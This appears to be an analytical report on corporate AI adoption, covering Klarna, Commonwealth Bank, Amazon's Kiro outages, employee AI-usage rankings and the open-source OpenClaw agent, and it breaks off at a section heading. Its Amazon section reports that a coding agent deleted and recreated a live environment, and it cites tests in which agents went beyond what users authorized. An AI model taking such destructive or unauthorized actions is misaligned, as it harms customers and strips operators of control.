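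Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026) reports a survey of 950 senior leaders by the accounting firm Grant Thornton. Boards had approved major AI investments at 75% of the organizations, and 48% of boards had set no expectations for governing AI. If both figures cover the same boards, at least 23% approved the money without setting expectations. A Grant Thornton partner told Axios that "Competitive FOMO is real", but this was the partner's interpretation, and boards may equally have been responding to shareholders who wanted lower costs. EY's September survey covered only public companies, so it can't show whether private firms, which have no stock price to support, bypass governance less often.

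**Staff who bring in AI themselves.** The ONS found that 55% of employees used AI for work or education, while 35% of firms used it. Bonney and colleagues found that workers in some US firms used AI even though the firm had not formally adopted it. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 31% of decision-makers believed their people used unapproved tools. One Canadian healthcare manager admitted to uploading company information to an AI app despite understanding the risk. An employee who connects an agent to a work account lets it do whatever that account can do, even though nobody at the company has decided whether it should have that authority.

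This explains especially well why companies lack lists of their agents and can't detect unauthorized ones. It doesn't explain the 47% in EY's survey that bypassed their own governance, because someone at those companies knew the rules and went around them. Competitive pressure is a more natural explanation, though a deadline can also come from an annual budget or a promise to a customer. EY could have learned a lot by asking who set the deadline and why.

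Comparing separate surveys can't show how many companies both fear falling behind and give agents more access than the agents need. If each were true of two-thirds of companies, both could be true of anywhere from one-third to two-thirds of them, or about 44% if the two were unrelated. Measuring the overlap would require a survey that asked the same companies about both.

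## Klarna and Commonwealth Bank: replacing customer service staff with AI, then reversing

Two companies that changed course in 2025 provide more detail than the surveys do. Klarna, a Swedish payments company known for "buy now, pay later" loans, handed most of its customer service chats to an AI assistant in early 2024. In May 2025, its chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had lowered quality. Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, announced that it would cut 45 call center jobs, saying a voice bot had made them unnecessary, but withdrew the cuts within weeks. Both companies kept using AI, though critics cite the two cases as warnings against relying on it too soon.

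### Klarna's assistant and the 700 agents

Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, tried ChatGPT in November 2022 and soon flew to San Francisco to offer Klarna to OpenAI as a "guinea pig". He tells the story in *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, an interview with Sequoia Capital, an investor in both companies. A Klarna team first built a tool that helped staff settle disputes, such as whether a package had arrived. The tool cleared a backlog that Klarna had always had, so the company tried letting AI answer customers directly.

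Some of Klarna's testing was accidental. The company's rule was that customers should always know when they were talking to AI, but a bug hid this in a few thousand conversations. Staff read the transcripts and concluded that the AI was doing well even when customers thought it was a person.

Klarna had meanwhile stopped hiring. Siemiatkowski said in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that the freeze began in October 2023. EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans* dates it to December and reports that it applied only to jobs outside engineering.

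In February 2024 Klarna announced its AI assistant's first results, and Fortune (2024) reported that the company expected a $40 million improvement in that year's profit. According to OpenAI's case study *Klarna*, the assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. It did the work of 700 full-time agents and resolved problems in under two minutes, down from 11. Repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents.

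Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna bought customer service from outside suppliers, so the 700 agents were not Klarna employees. He said Klarna now needed a little over 2,000 agents instead of 3,000. The $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for those suppliers and what it now expected to pay them.

Handling two-thirds of the chats with AI therefore reduced the number of agents by only about a quarter. The assistant probably handled the shorter, simpler chats, and agents may also have had work other than chat. The drop from 11 minutes to two also overstates the labor saved, because human agents often handle several chats at once. An agent with three open chats spends less than four minutes of work on each 11-minute conversation.

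### What the assistant could do and how Klarna judged it

Klarna's earlier tool had advised staff, but Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the new assistant resolved customers' problems "on its own". OpenAI lists refunds and returns among the tasks the assistant could manage. Neither Siemiatkowski nor OpenAI specified whether it could approve a refund or only start a request, or whether there was a limit on the amount. These details determine how much a malfunction could have cost, as the invented refund agent showed, and without them nobody outside Klarna can judge whether the assistant had too much authority.

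Klarna had some safeguards at launch. Customers could ask for a person, and the company compared the assistant's mistakes with those of human agents, aiming to make the assistant's rarer and less severe. Its use of average customer satisfaction to judge quality was weaker.

Average customer satisfaction can stay the same while service gets much worse for some customers. If human agents handle 900 simple chats and 100 difficult ones, and satisfy 80% of customers in each group, their overall satisfaction rate is 80%. An AI assistant that satisfies 85% of customers with simple problems and 35% of those with difficult ones has the same overall rate, but the number of unhappy customers with difficult problems rises from 20 to 65.

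The comparison with human agents also involved different groups of customers. Siemiatkowski told Sequoia that about 30% of customers did not use the assistant, and that most of them began by typing "Agent". If customers with difficult problems were more likely to avoid the assistant, the human agents got the harder cases, and equal satisfaction scores would make the assistant look better than it was. Klarna could have made the comparison fair by assigning customers at random to the assistant or a human agent, as Jabarian and Henkel did with job applicants, and reporting the results separately for difficult problems.

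### How much Klarna saved

Klarna's filing for a stock market listing shows the company's costs over a longer period. The newsletter Fintech Takes took the service costs below from the filing, and Banking Dive took the employee numbers from it.

| Year | Customer service and operations costs | Change | Full-time employees at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $287 million | | 5,527 |
| 2023 | $240 million | −16% | 4,352 |
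| 2024 | $203 million | −15% | 3,422 |

Service costs fell about as fast in the year before the assistant's launch as in the year after, so the decline in 2024 alone does not show that the assistant reduced them. The assistant may still have saved money. Purchases through Klarna grew by 27% between 2022 and 2024, so service might have cost more without it, and Klarna may already have made the easiest savings by 2023.

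The drop in the number of employees is even weaker evidence, although Klarna attributed it to AI in its filing. Munis (2026), in *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei*, reports that about 20% of Klarna's employees leave voluntarily each year. A company that loses 20% of its staff in a year and hires almost nobody will shrink by about a fifth with or without AI, though AI may have made Klarna's hiring freeze easier to manage.

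Klarna also had a reason to present AI as the cause. By December 2024 it had confidentially submitted a draft registration for its listing, and Fortune (2024) reported that an AI-generated version of Siemiatkowski had presented its most recent earnings. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, later wondered how much of the claimed saving was for appearances before the listing, according to the trade publication CX Dive. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the purpose of publishing the figures was to warn policymakers about AI's effect on jobs. Both motives are plausible, and investors would have seen the figures either way.

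### What Klarna reversed in May 2025

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* adds that Klarna was testing what he called an "Uber-type of setup", in which people could log in and work remotely. He hoped these workers would eventually replace the few thousand human agents Klarna still used through suppliers.

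Under that plan, the new human agents would replace other human agents. Klarna had never stopped using human agents, and Siemiatkowski had said in 2024 that customers could still reach one, so his 2025 promise that there would "always" be a human was not a new policy. It is unclear whether the drop in quality he described was in the assistant's answers or in the service from outsourced agents whom Klarna had hired cheaply. His next remark, that investing in human support was the way forward, fits either reading.

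March (2025) reported in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that within two weeks he was correcting the impression that he had lost faith in AI. Klarna had also claimed in its first-quarter 2025 results that consumer satisfaction had not dropped after the assistant's launch.

Leggett was not persuaded, telling CX Dive that Klarna had "overpivoted" to cutting costs and that customers complained of generic answers and an assistant that couldn't handle complicated questions. Outsiders would see complaints like these in the satisfaction example above, though complaints alone don't show how many customers had the problem. CX Dive also reports that Klarna laid off experienced service representatives, which conflicts with Siemiatkowski's account that suppliers employed them. Klarna could have lost their knowledge anyway if the suppliers moved them to other clients.

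In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million. Klarna's customer service and operations costs rose to $50 million in the third quarter, from $42 million a year earlier. That rise is consistent with the savings he claimed, because Klarna had 32% more active users and its cost per user fell by about 10%, from 49 cents to 44 cents for the quarter.

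### Commonwealth Bank and the calls that did not fall

Commonwealth Bank announced its cuts at the end of July 2025. *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (Campbell, 2025) puts the total at 90 jobs, including the 45 in direct banking at the center of the dispute. According to ITPro, the bank claimed its new bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said this was the first time an employer had told it of job cuts caused by AI.

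Even if the bank was right about the 2,000 calls a week, they do not obviously amount to 45 jobs. That is about 44 calls a week per job, or about nine per working day. If a call center worker takes 40 calls a day, ten people could have handled all 2,000. The bank may have had other reasons for choosing 45, and some of those employees may have had other duties, but the published figure does not justify the cut.

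Staff told the Finance Sector Union that calls were in fact increasing. The union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. It also says the bank would not be open about call volumes, so the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

Both sides' accounts could be true. If weekly calls rose from 50,000 before the bot was introduced to 55,000 afterward, and the bot handled 2,000 of them, staff would have 53,000 to answer, 3,000 more than before. Nobody has shown that the bot caused the increase, but the bank still needed enough staff to answer the remaining calls.

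The bank reversed the job cuts by August 21. In HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, it said that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", that the jobs were not redundant, and that it had apologized. According to the union, managers admitted they had not properly considered that the rise in calls would continue for months. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* reported that the 45 workers could keep their jobs, look for another role at the bank or leave. The bank also began a review of its internal processes, according to The Market Online.

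The bot seems to have had little authority. In a statement quoted in Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025), the bank described it as a way of "automating simple queries", which doesn't suggest that it could move money. The bank's mistake was to give up staff before it knew how many it would need. It would also need those staff to take the calls if the bot failed, and a bank can switch off a bot much faster than it can replace people, some of whom had worked there for decades. The bank could have reduced this risk cheaply by collecting a few more months of call records before making any redundancies.

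Commonwealth Bank's error came to light quickly because its phone staff could see it and had a union that could take the bank to a tribunal. Klarna's outsourced customer service agents worked for other companies and had less standing to challenge its figures, so Klarna relied more on its own measurements to find out that something was wrong.

### Did Klarna play Kodak's part?

Like Kodak in 1989, Klarna was a well-known company that announced large savings early and had a supplier with an interest in repeating the claim. That supplier, OpenAI, published the launch figures as a case study, and other vendors were promoting Klarna's example within weeks. *Klarna AI assistant* (2024), from the support-bot vendor My AskAI, led with the 700 agents and the $40 million, and *What Klarna’s AI Assistant Accomplished*, from the software company HubSpot, presented Klarna as a model.

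The best evidence of demand comes from Sequoia Capital, which wrote in 2024 that every company it talked to wanted to know "How do we get the Klarna customer support thing?" Sequoia owned shares in Klarna and OpenAI, so it benefited from that impression, and the companies that asked did not necessarily cut staff. In the same interview, Sequoia's Pat Grady said that many people had considered something similar but very few had done it.

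No company is known to have replaced its service staff because Klarna had. Commonwealth Bank is a poor candidate because it justified its cuts by its own call volumes and announced them two months after Siemiatkowski's widely reported admission about quality. If the bank had been following Klarna closely, that admission should have made it more careful.

One way to test whether Klarna's example influenced Sequoia's other portfolio companies is to compare them with similar companies backed by other investors. If the example spread through Sequoia, its companies should have adopted support bots sooner after February 2024 than the others, without having been ahead before then. Until someone makes that comparison, the evidence shows little more than that Klarna was a popular sales example.

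Any company that copied Klarna would have had trouble reproducing what made its assistant work. Siemiatkowski was "cagey" with Sequoia about how it worked because he considered that a strategic advantage, but he did say that it depended on manuals detailed enough for a newcomer to answer a question correctly. A company with worse manuals could buy the same model, expect the same savings and get much worse answers. HubSpot did tell its readers that Klarna had kept human agents for complex problems.

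Klarna's own haste is hard to attribute to imitation, because Siemiatkowski wanted to try OpenAI's products before everyone else did. A company can launch too early because it wants to be first as well as because it fears being last. Klarna could also expect the rewards that companies get for announcing a fashionable technology.

### How often do companies rehire after AI cuts?

Commonwealth Bank withdrew its redundancies within weeks, and Klarna planned to replace one group of human agents with another. Neither is a clear example of a company that dismissed people, found that AI could not do their work and rehired them, but a count of "AI rehiring" based on news reports could easily include both.

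There is little good evidence on how often companies rehire after replacing staff with AI. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) discusses Klarna alongside an IBM survey in which only one in four AI projects delivered the promised return. That figure doesn't measure rehiring, because a disappointing project may not have cut any jobs, and a company may rehire even after a project that delivered its return. ITPro describes Commonwealth Bank as one of many organizations scrapping plans for automated customer support, but an organization can scrap such plans without rehiring anyone.

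A useful survey would select companies that had cut particular jobs and named AI as the reason, then record who was doing that work a year or two later. It would have to include contractors and offshore staff, because otherwise a company that dismissed 100 employees and later took on 100 people through a supplier would appear to have replaced them all with AI. It would also have to record why companies rehired, since they can need more staff when demand grows, even if the AI works well.

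### Failures or adjustments

Since their reversals, both companies have continued to cut jobs and extend their use of AI. Klarna had fewer than 3,000 employees in February 2026, Munis reports, and Siemiatkowski expected it to have fewer than 2,000 by 2030, without layoffs. In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Klarna reported that revenue had grown 104% since late 2022 while operating expenses had fallen 8%. *Klarna Strategy Playbook 2026* (2026), by the consultancy WhiteSight, puts the assistant's share of customer service chats at 80%, up from two-thirds at launch.

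Commonwealth Bank's later cuts far exceed the 45 jobs it restored. In July 2026 it announced 176 job losses in technology and engineering and denied that the work was going overseas, according to iTnews' *CBA to cut 176 technology and engineering roles*. iTnews also reported that the bank was extending an AI "orchestration agent" beyond its retail business. The union called further technology cuts in September "savage", according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026). The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) forecast that the bank's losses would reach 1,000 jobs by the end of the year. Some of these losses may be due to offshoring, so the total does not show how many jobs AI replaced.

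"Adjustment" describes Klarna's change better than "reversal". The company kept the assistant, spent less on service per user and put more emphasis on human support, which could be a sensible response to experience. Calling Commonwealth Bank's change an adjustment would understate the error in its original decision. The bank had the call records and misjudged them, and its success with AI elsewhere would not make that assessment more careful.

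Continued use of AI does not prove that either company now has adequate safeguards. Ed Husic, who chairs the parliamentary committee that called in Australia's bank bosses in November 2026, questioned whether directors' insurance would cover boards that had not thought through their use of AI. If the insurance does not cover them, directors will have a personal reason to ask for better forecasts before approving more job cuts.

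Klarna's planned shopping assistant will need different checks from its customer service assistant. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), a press release of November 17, announced the opening of a waiting list for an assistant that finds products, buys them for the customer and handles returns. An unwanted purchase creates a debt and a delivery that someone has to undo, whereas a vague answer about a late fee annoys a customer. Satisfaction scores from customer service chats are therefore little help in deciding how much the assistant may spend without asking.

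## Amazon's usage target and the outages linked to its coding agents

Amazon launched Kiro, an AI agent that writes and changes software, in July 2025. By February 2026, its leaders had set a goal for 80% of developers to use AI coding tools every week, and some employees were blaming those tools for service failures. Amazon rejects much of their account. The dispute is about what engineers let AI do to systems that customers were already using, while the company was pressing them to use it, whereas Klarna and Commonwealth Bank misjudged how much work AI could take over from people.

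Amazon put pressure on staff in several ways. *If Amazon Ring staff want a promotion* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that in the month Kiro launched, Amazon's smart-home business began requiring employees seeking promotion to prove that they had used AI. In November, two senior vice presidents told engineers that Kiro was now the company's recommended coding tool and that Amazon would not support additional tools from other companies. *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (Reuters, 2025) adds that Amazon had marked OpenAI's competing agent, Codex, "Do Not Use" a month earlier.

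### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer stopped working in mainland China for 13 hours. The tool shows customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing division, what they are spending. The *Financial Times* reported the outage on February 20, 2026, citing four people familiar with it. They said engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. According to GeekWire, a senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent fix a problem without human intervention, and called the result "small but entirely foreseeable".

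In a blog post the same day, Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that an engineer, or a tool the engineer is running, can use). It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. According to the company, only one service in one of its 39 regions had gone down, computing, storage and databases had kept working, and no customer had contacted it about the outage. A spokesperson called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", and told The Stack that Kiro "requests authorization before taking any action" by default and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

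The newspaper's sources also described another recent disruption involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". But a spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the company was disputing only where it happened.

The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. An agent can delete only what its permissions allow, so the outage could have required both an overly broad role and a destructive choice by the agent. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* reports that Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change before releasing it, but in this case it had the permissions of the engineer operating it.

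The broad role allowed Kiro to delete the environment, but it doesn't explain why nobody stopped the deletion. Either an engineer approved it when Kiro asked for authorization, or someone had changed the default setting so that Kiro didn't ask. Neither Amazon's post nor its spokesperson's statement specifies which, and the two mistakes need different remedies. A clearer warning or a second reviewer might have helped an engineer who approved the deletion, whereas a company can address disabled prompts by preventing staff from turning them off.

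Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but excess permissions become more dangerous when an agent inherits them. An engineer may be able to delete a live system for years without considering it, while an agent searching for a way to finish its task may treat every available command as an option. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents sometimes went beyond what the user had authorized. Ordinary automation can still do more damage than an agent. In October 2025, a bug in Amazon's automation software caused a 15-hour AWS outage that disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and other services, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

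The harm was small by most measures. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, objects that "one of 39 regions" understates the harm, because Cost Explorer went down for all of AWS's separate Chinese system. Even so, customers only lost access to a spending report, and their own websites stayed up.

By Amazon's account, this agent had more authority than anyone had intended. Limiting a role's permissions is a standard precaution that the company could have taken beforehand, so this use of Kiro was premature. The incident is much weaker evidence that Amazon adopted agents prematurely in general, because a company with thousands of engineers will have some misconfigured roles however careful its policy is.

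### Lost orders in March 2026

Amazon's shopping website, which runs on a separate organization's systems, had four severe incidents in one week in early March 2026. NDTV describes two of them, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider. On March 2, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. The documents named Amazon's AI assistant, Q, as one of the causes. On March 5, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after someone released a change without following the formal documentation and approval process.

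Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the shopping site's technology and one of the two signers of the Kiro memo, devoted part of a weekly meeting on March 10 to the outages. A briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a recent "trend of incidents" and mentioned new uses of generative AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established" (Ars Technica, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, 2026). According to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026), the *Financial Times* saw two versions of the document and reported that someone had removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Whoever removed it may have been hiding an embarrassing finding or correcting a mistaken one.

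In another rebuttal, published on March 11, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that one incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless described the cause as "unrelated to AI", saying that its systems had allowed an engineering team's error to spread further than it should have. The company is right that better barriers would have contained the error, but the bad advice still contributed to it.

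Limiting the AI tool's permissions would not have prevented that mistake, because the tool only gave advice and a person acted on it. In December, the agent had made the change itself. Firms that treat both as "AI outages" may choose the wrong fix, such as restricting a tool that could not change anything or updating a wiki when the problem is an agent's permissions.

If the March 2 outage was the one Amazon linked to AI, it accounts for only about 2% of the orders lost in the two outages. The much larger loss followed a change that skipped the approval process. Skipping approval would have been dangerous whether a person or an AI wrote the change. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, an excerpt of the Business Insider report, says that in some of the failures a rule requiring two people to authorize a change was missing or bypassed.

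AI could still have contributed without writing any of the faulty code. NDTV reports that AI had allowed Amazon's engineers to release more code, which caused problems for the usual reviews. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a week, 2% of them are faulty, and reviewers catch 90% of the faults. Two faulty changes get through. If AI doubles the number of changes at the same fault rate, the same reviewers have half as long for each, and suppose they then catch only 80% of the faults. Eight faulty changes get through, four times as many, and people may have written some of them by hand.

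Amazon also laid off about 14,000 corporate employees in October 2025 and 16,000 more in January 2026. Quinn argues that the company was laying people off, requiring those who remained to use AI, and then blaming them for supervising it badly. Amazon could test whether overloaded reviewers were the problem by comparing the number of changes per reviewer in teams that had outages and teams that did not.

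### Whether Amazon required senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes

Treadwell reportedly told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Rogelberg, for *‘Proceed with caution’* (2026), that it had no such requirement. It also denied in its blog post that it had introduced new approval rules for engineers who used AI tools.

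Amazon tightened its rules for critical systems, according to the internal documents. A 90-day "code safety reset" covered about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers working on them had to get two people to review each change, document it in an internal approval tool, and pass automated reliability checks. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports the reset alongside Amazon's denial that junior and mid-level engineers need senior approval for every AI-assisted change. The denial and the reset are consistent if the new rules applied to every change to those systems, with or without AI.

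A general rule is also better than the one Amazon denied. If only AI-assisted changes need a senior engineer's approval, a junior engineer in a hurry has a reason not to mention the AI. And once 80% of developers use AI every week, most changes will probably involve some AI.

Amazon has a commercial interest in these denials because it sells AI tools to its cloud customers. The unnamed employees may have had grievances, especially during layoffs. The most informative evidence is therefore the admission about safeguards in the briefing note, since Amazon's managers wrote it for their own use and had nothing to gain by exaggerating the problem. However, the admission covers only new uses of AI and does not include a count of them.

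### What an 80% target counts

A weekly usage target measures how many developers use AI, not what they use it for. An engineer who asks one question about a program counts as much as one who lets an agent change live systems all week. If 800 of 1,000 developers use AI only to explain code, the company meets its target with almost no risk to its services. The danger is much greater if only 100 developers use AI but their agents have permission to delete those services, even though usage is just 10%.

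The target can still be useful. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, said that most people will not try something new without an incentive (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). A developer who is slower during the first month with an agent may give up before discovering what it does well. But Luria worried that if a company rewards use itself, employees will use AI whether or not it helps.

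A usage target also omits the reasons behind it. Suppose executives want more AI use because investors are asking about it, rivals have it, and they think it will save money, but they give managers only a percentage to reach. A manager whose team is at 60% can satisfy the executives by raising that number, even if the team has already found that AI doesn't help with the rest of its work. The engineers then feel the pressure from investors and rivals without knowing whether either group has any evidence about their particular job. The Decoder reports that one Amazon employee said there was "just so much pressure to use these tools".

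An internal ranking called KiroRank also scored Amazon employees by how many tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process) they used. Some employees gave agents pointless tasks to raise their rank. One did so after hearing in a performance review that they were not using AI enough, according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026). Amazon says it does not require teams to use AI or judge employees by how much they use it. This is hard to reconcile with the smart-home unit's promotion rule, unless the unit has dropped that rule. Amazon also says employees built KiroRank as an unofficial test version. Fortune (2026) reports that the company closed the ranking on May 29, 2026.

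Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." According to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, Amazon now uses a measure called "normalised deployments", which tracks how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. The measure is harder to inflate with pointless questions, but it still rewards releasing code whether or not the code breaks something. Amazon could fix that by not counting changes that engineers later had to reverse.

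No published evidence connects the target to the outages. The engineer who ran Kiro in December might have chosen it without the target, and Amazon says the March 5 change involved no AI-written code. A stronger case for a link would need evidence that teams under more pressure to use AI gave their agents wider permissions or had more failures than similar teams under less pressure.

### Rankings and spending targets at other companies

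Other technology companies also ranked staff by AI use or told them how much to spend on it. The table draws mainly on Gergely in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers.

| Company | What it measured | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Shopify | A ranking of staff by tokens used, from 2025 | The company renamed it a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition |
| Microsoft | A dashboard of the heaviest users, from January 2026 | An engineer admitted inflating their use to avoid looking behind |
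| Meta | An employee's ranking of token use across about 85,000 staff | The company removed it in April 2026 after press reports |
| Salesforce | A minimum of $170 a month per engineer on two AI tools | Engineers paid for projects they never meant to use |

Some Salesforce engineers looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average. If everyone does this, the average keeps rising without any change in the work. When each engineer spends 5% more than the previous week's average, spending doubles in about 14 weeks. Imitation pressure among individuals inside a company can therefore raise spending without anyone judging whether the tools are worth the money.

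A Meta developer told Gergely that someone there who cared more about producing a lot of code than about its quality seemed to have caused some outages by using AI-generated code carelessly. This is one person's impression, but it connects outages to the desire to produce more code, a connection missing from the Amazon evidence.

Shopify combined its dashboard with a safeguard. If a person's AI spending jumps within a day, the company can cut off their access until they confirm the use was deliberate. Its head of engineering said this had stopped runaway agents and uncovered faults in the company's systems. He also asked the heaviest users what they were doing. A company can therefore encourage staff to use AI and still limit the damage, and its usage figures may help it notice a malfunctioning agent.

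### Copying rivals, or selling a product

Amazon had reasons to imitate. Reuters noted in November 2025 that the company was fighting a reputation for trailing OpenAI and Google in AI tools. But Amazon also had a commercial interest in its engineers using Kiro, which it sells by subscription. The November memo told engineers that the company would use their feedback to "aggressively improve" its products, and Kiro would be hard to recommend to customers if Amazon's own engineers avoided it.

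Amazon's choice of tool fits the commercial explanation better than imitation. A company that wanted to copy successful rivals would probably have let its engineers use popular tools such as Cursor, Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Amazon steered them away from new outside tools and toward its own, Kiro. Tangermann reports in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool* that the company gave way in May 2026 and allowed Codex and Claude after employees kept asking for them. The engineers apparently cared more about which tool worked for them than about Kiro's sales.

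If any AI tool counts toward the 80% target, as heise online's description suggests, Amazon's interest in selling Kiro is a weaker explanation for the target. Amazon would still have a financial interest in such a target, because it has invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and sells computing power to AI companies. It planned to spend $200 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. Amazon can more easily convince investors that people will use all this computing power if its own staff use it heavily.

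Shopify, which runs software for online shops, had no comparable coding agent or AI model to promote, so a commercial motive does not explain its ranking. Salesforce sells agents but was tracking what its engineers spent on other companies' coding tools. Imitation could explain why several companies adopted similar practices within about a year, but so could improvements in the tools, which reached all of them at the same time. Employees built the rankings at Amazon and Meta, which suggests the idea may have spread among engineers as well as executives.

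Some of the enthusiasm also came from results. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer had become five to ten times as productive by spending the equivalent of his own salary on tokens. Experience at Amazon was mixed. In *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything* (Bansal, 2026), a developer said that Kiro often produced flawed code and that she and many colleagues did not feel much faster. Both are individual opinions, but they illustrate why a single usage target suits some engineers better than others.

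The evidence best supports a commercial motive for the push toward Kiro, while imitation is a plausible reason for the broader usage target. Neither motive explains why a role had too many permissions. A company that sells an agent has more to lose than most from a public failure, so it has an especially good reason to limit the agent before pushing employees to use it.

### Peer review and read-only agents

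After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access, meaning access to the live systems that customers use. The Stack pointed out that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. A colleague who has to approve each change could catch a deletion before it happens, but if the colleague only approves an engineer's access for a week, an agent using that access can still delete something during that week.

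Amazon described the December event as very limited but added safeguards anyway, which is better than treating a small loss as proof that the system works. It also updated its internal guidance after the wiki mistake in March. The 90-day reset was temporary, but Treadwell promised longer-lasting safeguards, some using fixed rules and others using AI agents.

The team that runs Kiro's own service has since described a more cautious arrangement. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) reports that the team's agent investigates alarms at night and in one case produced a diagnosis in under 14 minutes. The agent can read the team's AWS accounts but not change them, and with that access it could not have deleted the Cost Explorer environment. Nearly 97% of its actions only read information, and an engineer decides what to do about the diagnosis.

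Amazon is still pursuing agents that work alone. InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Amazon released Kiro Crew, which lets several agents continue jobs, such as moving software between systems, without active supervision. *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) describes how thousands of agents wrote every line of a program that imitates AWS on a developer's own computer. Engineers can test such a program before anyone downloads it, so a mistake made while writing it does not take down a live service.

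In November 2026, Amazon also revised its guidelines for software engineers' roles to emphasize results for customers over AI usage, according to *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026).

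## The rapid spread of the OpenClaw agent in early 2026

Amazon's managers pushed engineers to use an agent, but many employees installed OpenClaw before their employers had made any decision about it. OpenClaw is a free, open-source program by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger that runs on the user's own computer. The user connects it to mail, calendars, files and other accounts, then uses a messaging app to send it requests, such as clearing an inbox or checking in for a flight. Gordon (2026) explains in *‘Raise a lobster’* that OpenClaw is a harness, not a model. The user chooses a model from an AI company, and OpenClaw supplies a memory, connections to tools, and instructions for splitting a goal into smaller tasks.

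### How fast it spread

Steinberger's first code for OpenClaw dates from November 25, 2025, according to Willison (2026). *Agents Unleashed* traces the program's sudden popularity to a late January post on the technology forum Hacker News. By February 15, about 600 people had contributed code, and OpenClaw had 196,000 stars on GitHub, where programmers share their work and star projects they like. Adela (2026) reports in *Star History Monthly Feb 2026* that OpenClaw's website drew two million visitors in one week.

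Steinberger put a chart of the stars on the project's front page, so people who came to find out what OpenClaw did also learned how popular it was. The Italian and European experiments gave firms a similar figure, but it was the number of adopters. A star takes one click and doesn't show that the person installed OpenClaw. In mid-March, SecurityScorecard counted 85,000 active copies in China and 48,900 in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s platform economy is an AI deployment engine*. The combined total was well below the number of stars a month earlier.

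Developers in Silicon Valley were among OpenClaw's early enthusiasts. People in China later used it for product management, replying to takeout customers and translating livestreams. These examples don't show how much of the use was for work.

### What the default settings left out

OpenClaw was both appealing and dangerous because users could customize it however they liked and it had few limits unless they added them. Ben Seri, a co-founder of Zafran Security, told Fortune (2026) that "the only rule is that it has no rules." China Daily (2026) reported that China's national cyber emergency team called the default security settings "extremely fragile". Many users also left their copies directly exposed to the public internet, according to *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026).

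A typical user also gave the agent a risky combination of permissions to read private data, communicate with the outside world, and take in material from strangers, such as emails and web pages.

For a while, OpenClaw was hard to install, which kept out many of the people least able to make it safe. Xiong's *Raising Claws* describes a Chinese lawyer who needed seven hours over two attempts to install it and a content marketer who never managed to. Cloud companies then offered one-click installation. A copy on a cloud server can't delete files from the user's laptop, but it can still act on any account the user connects. A user who could not install the program without help is also unlikely to check its permissions.

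### Summer Yue's inbox

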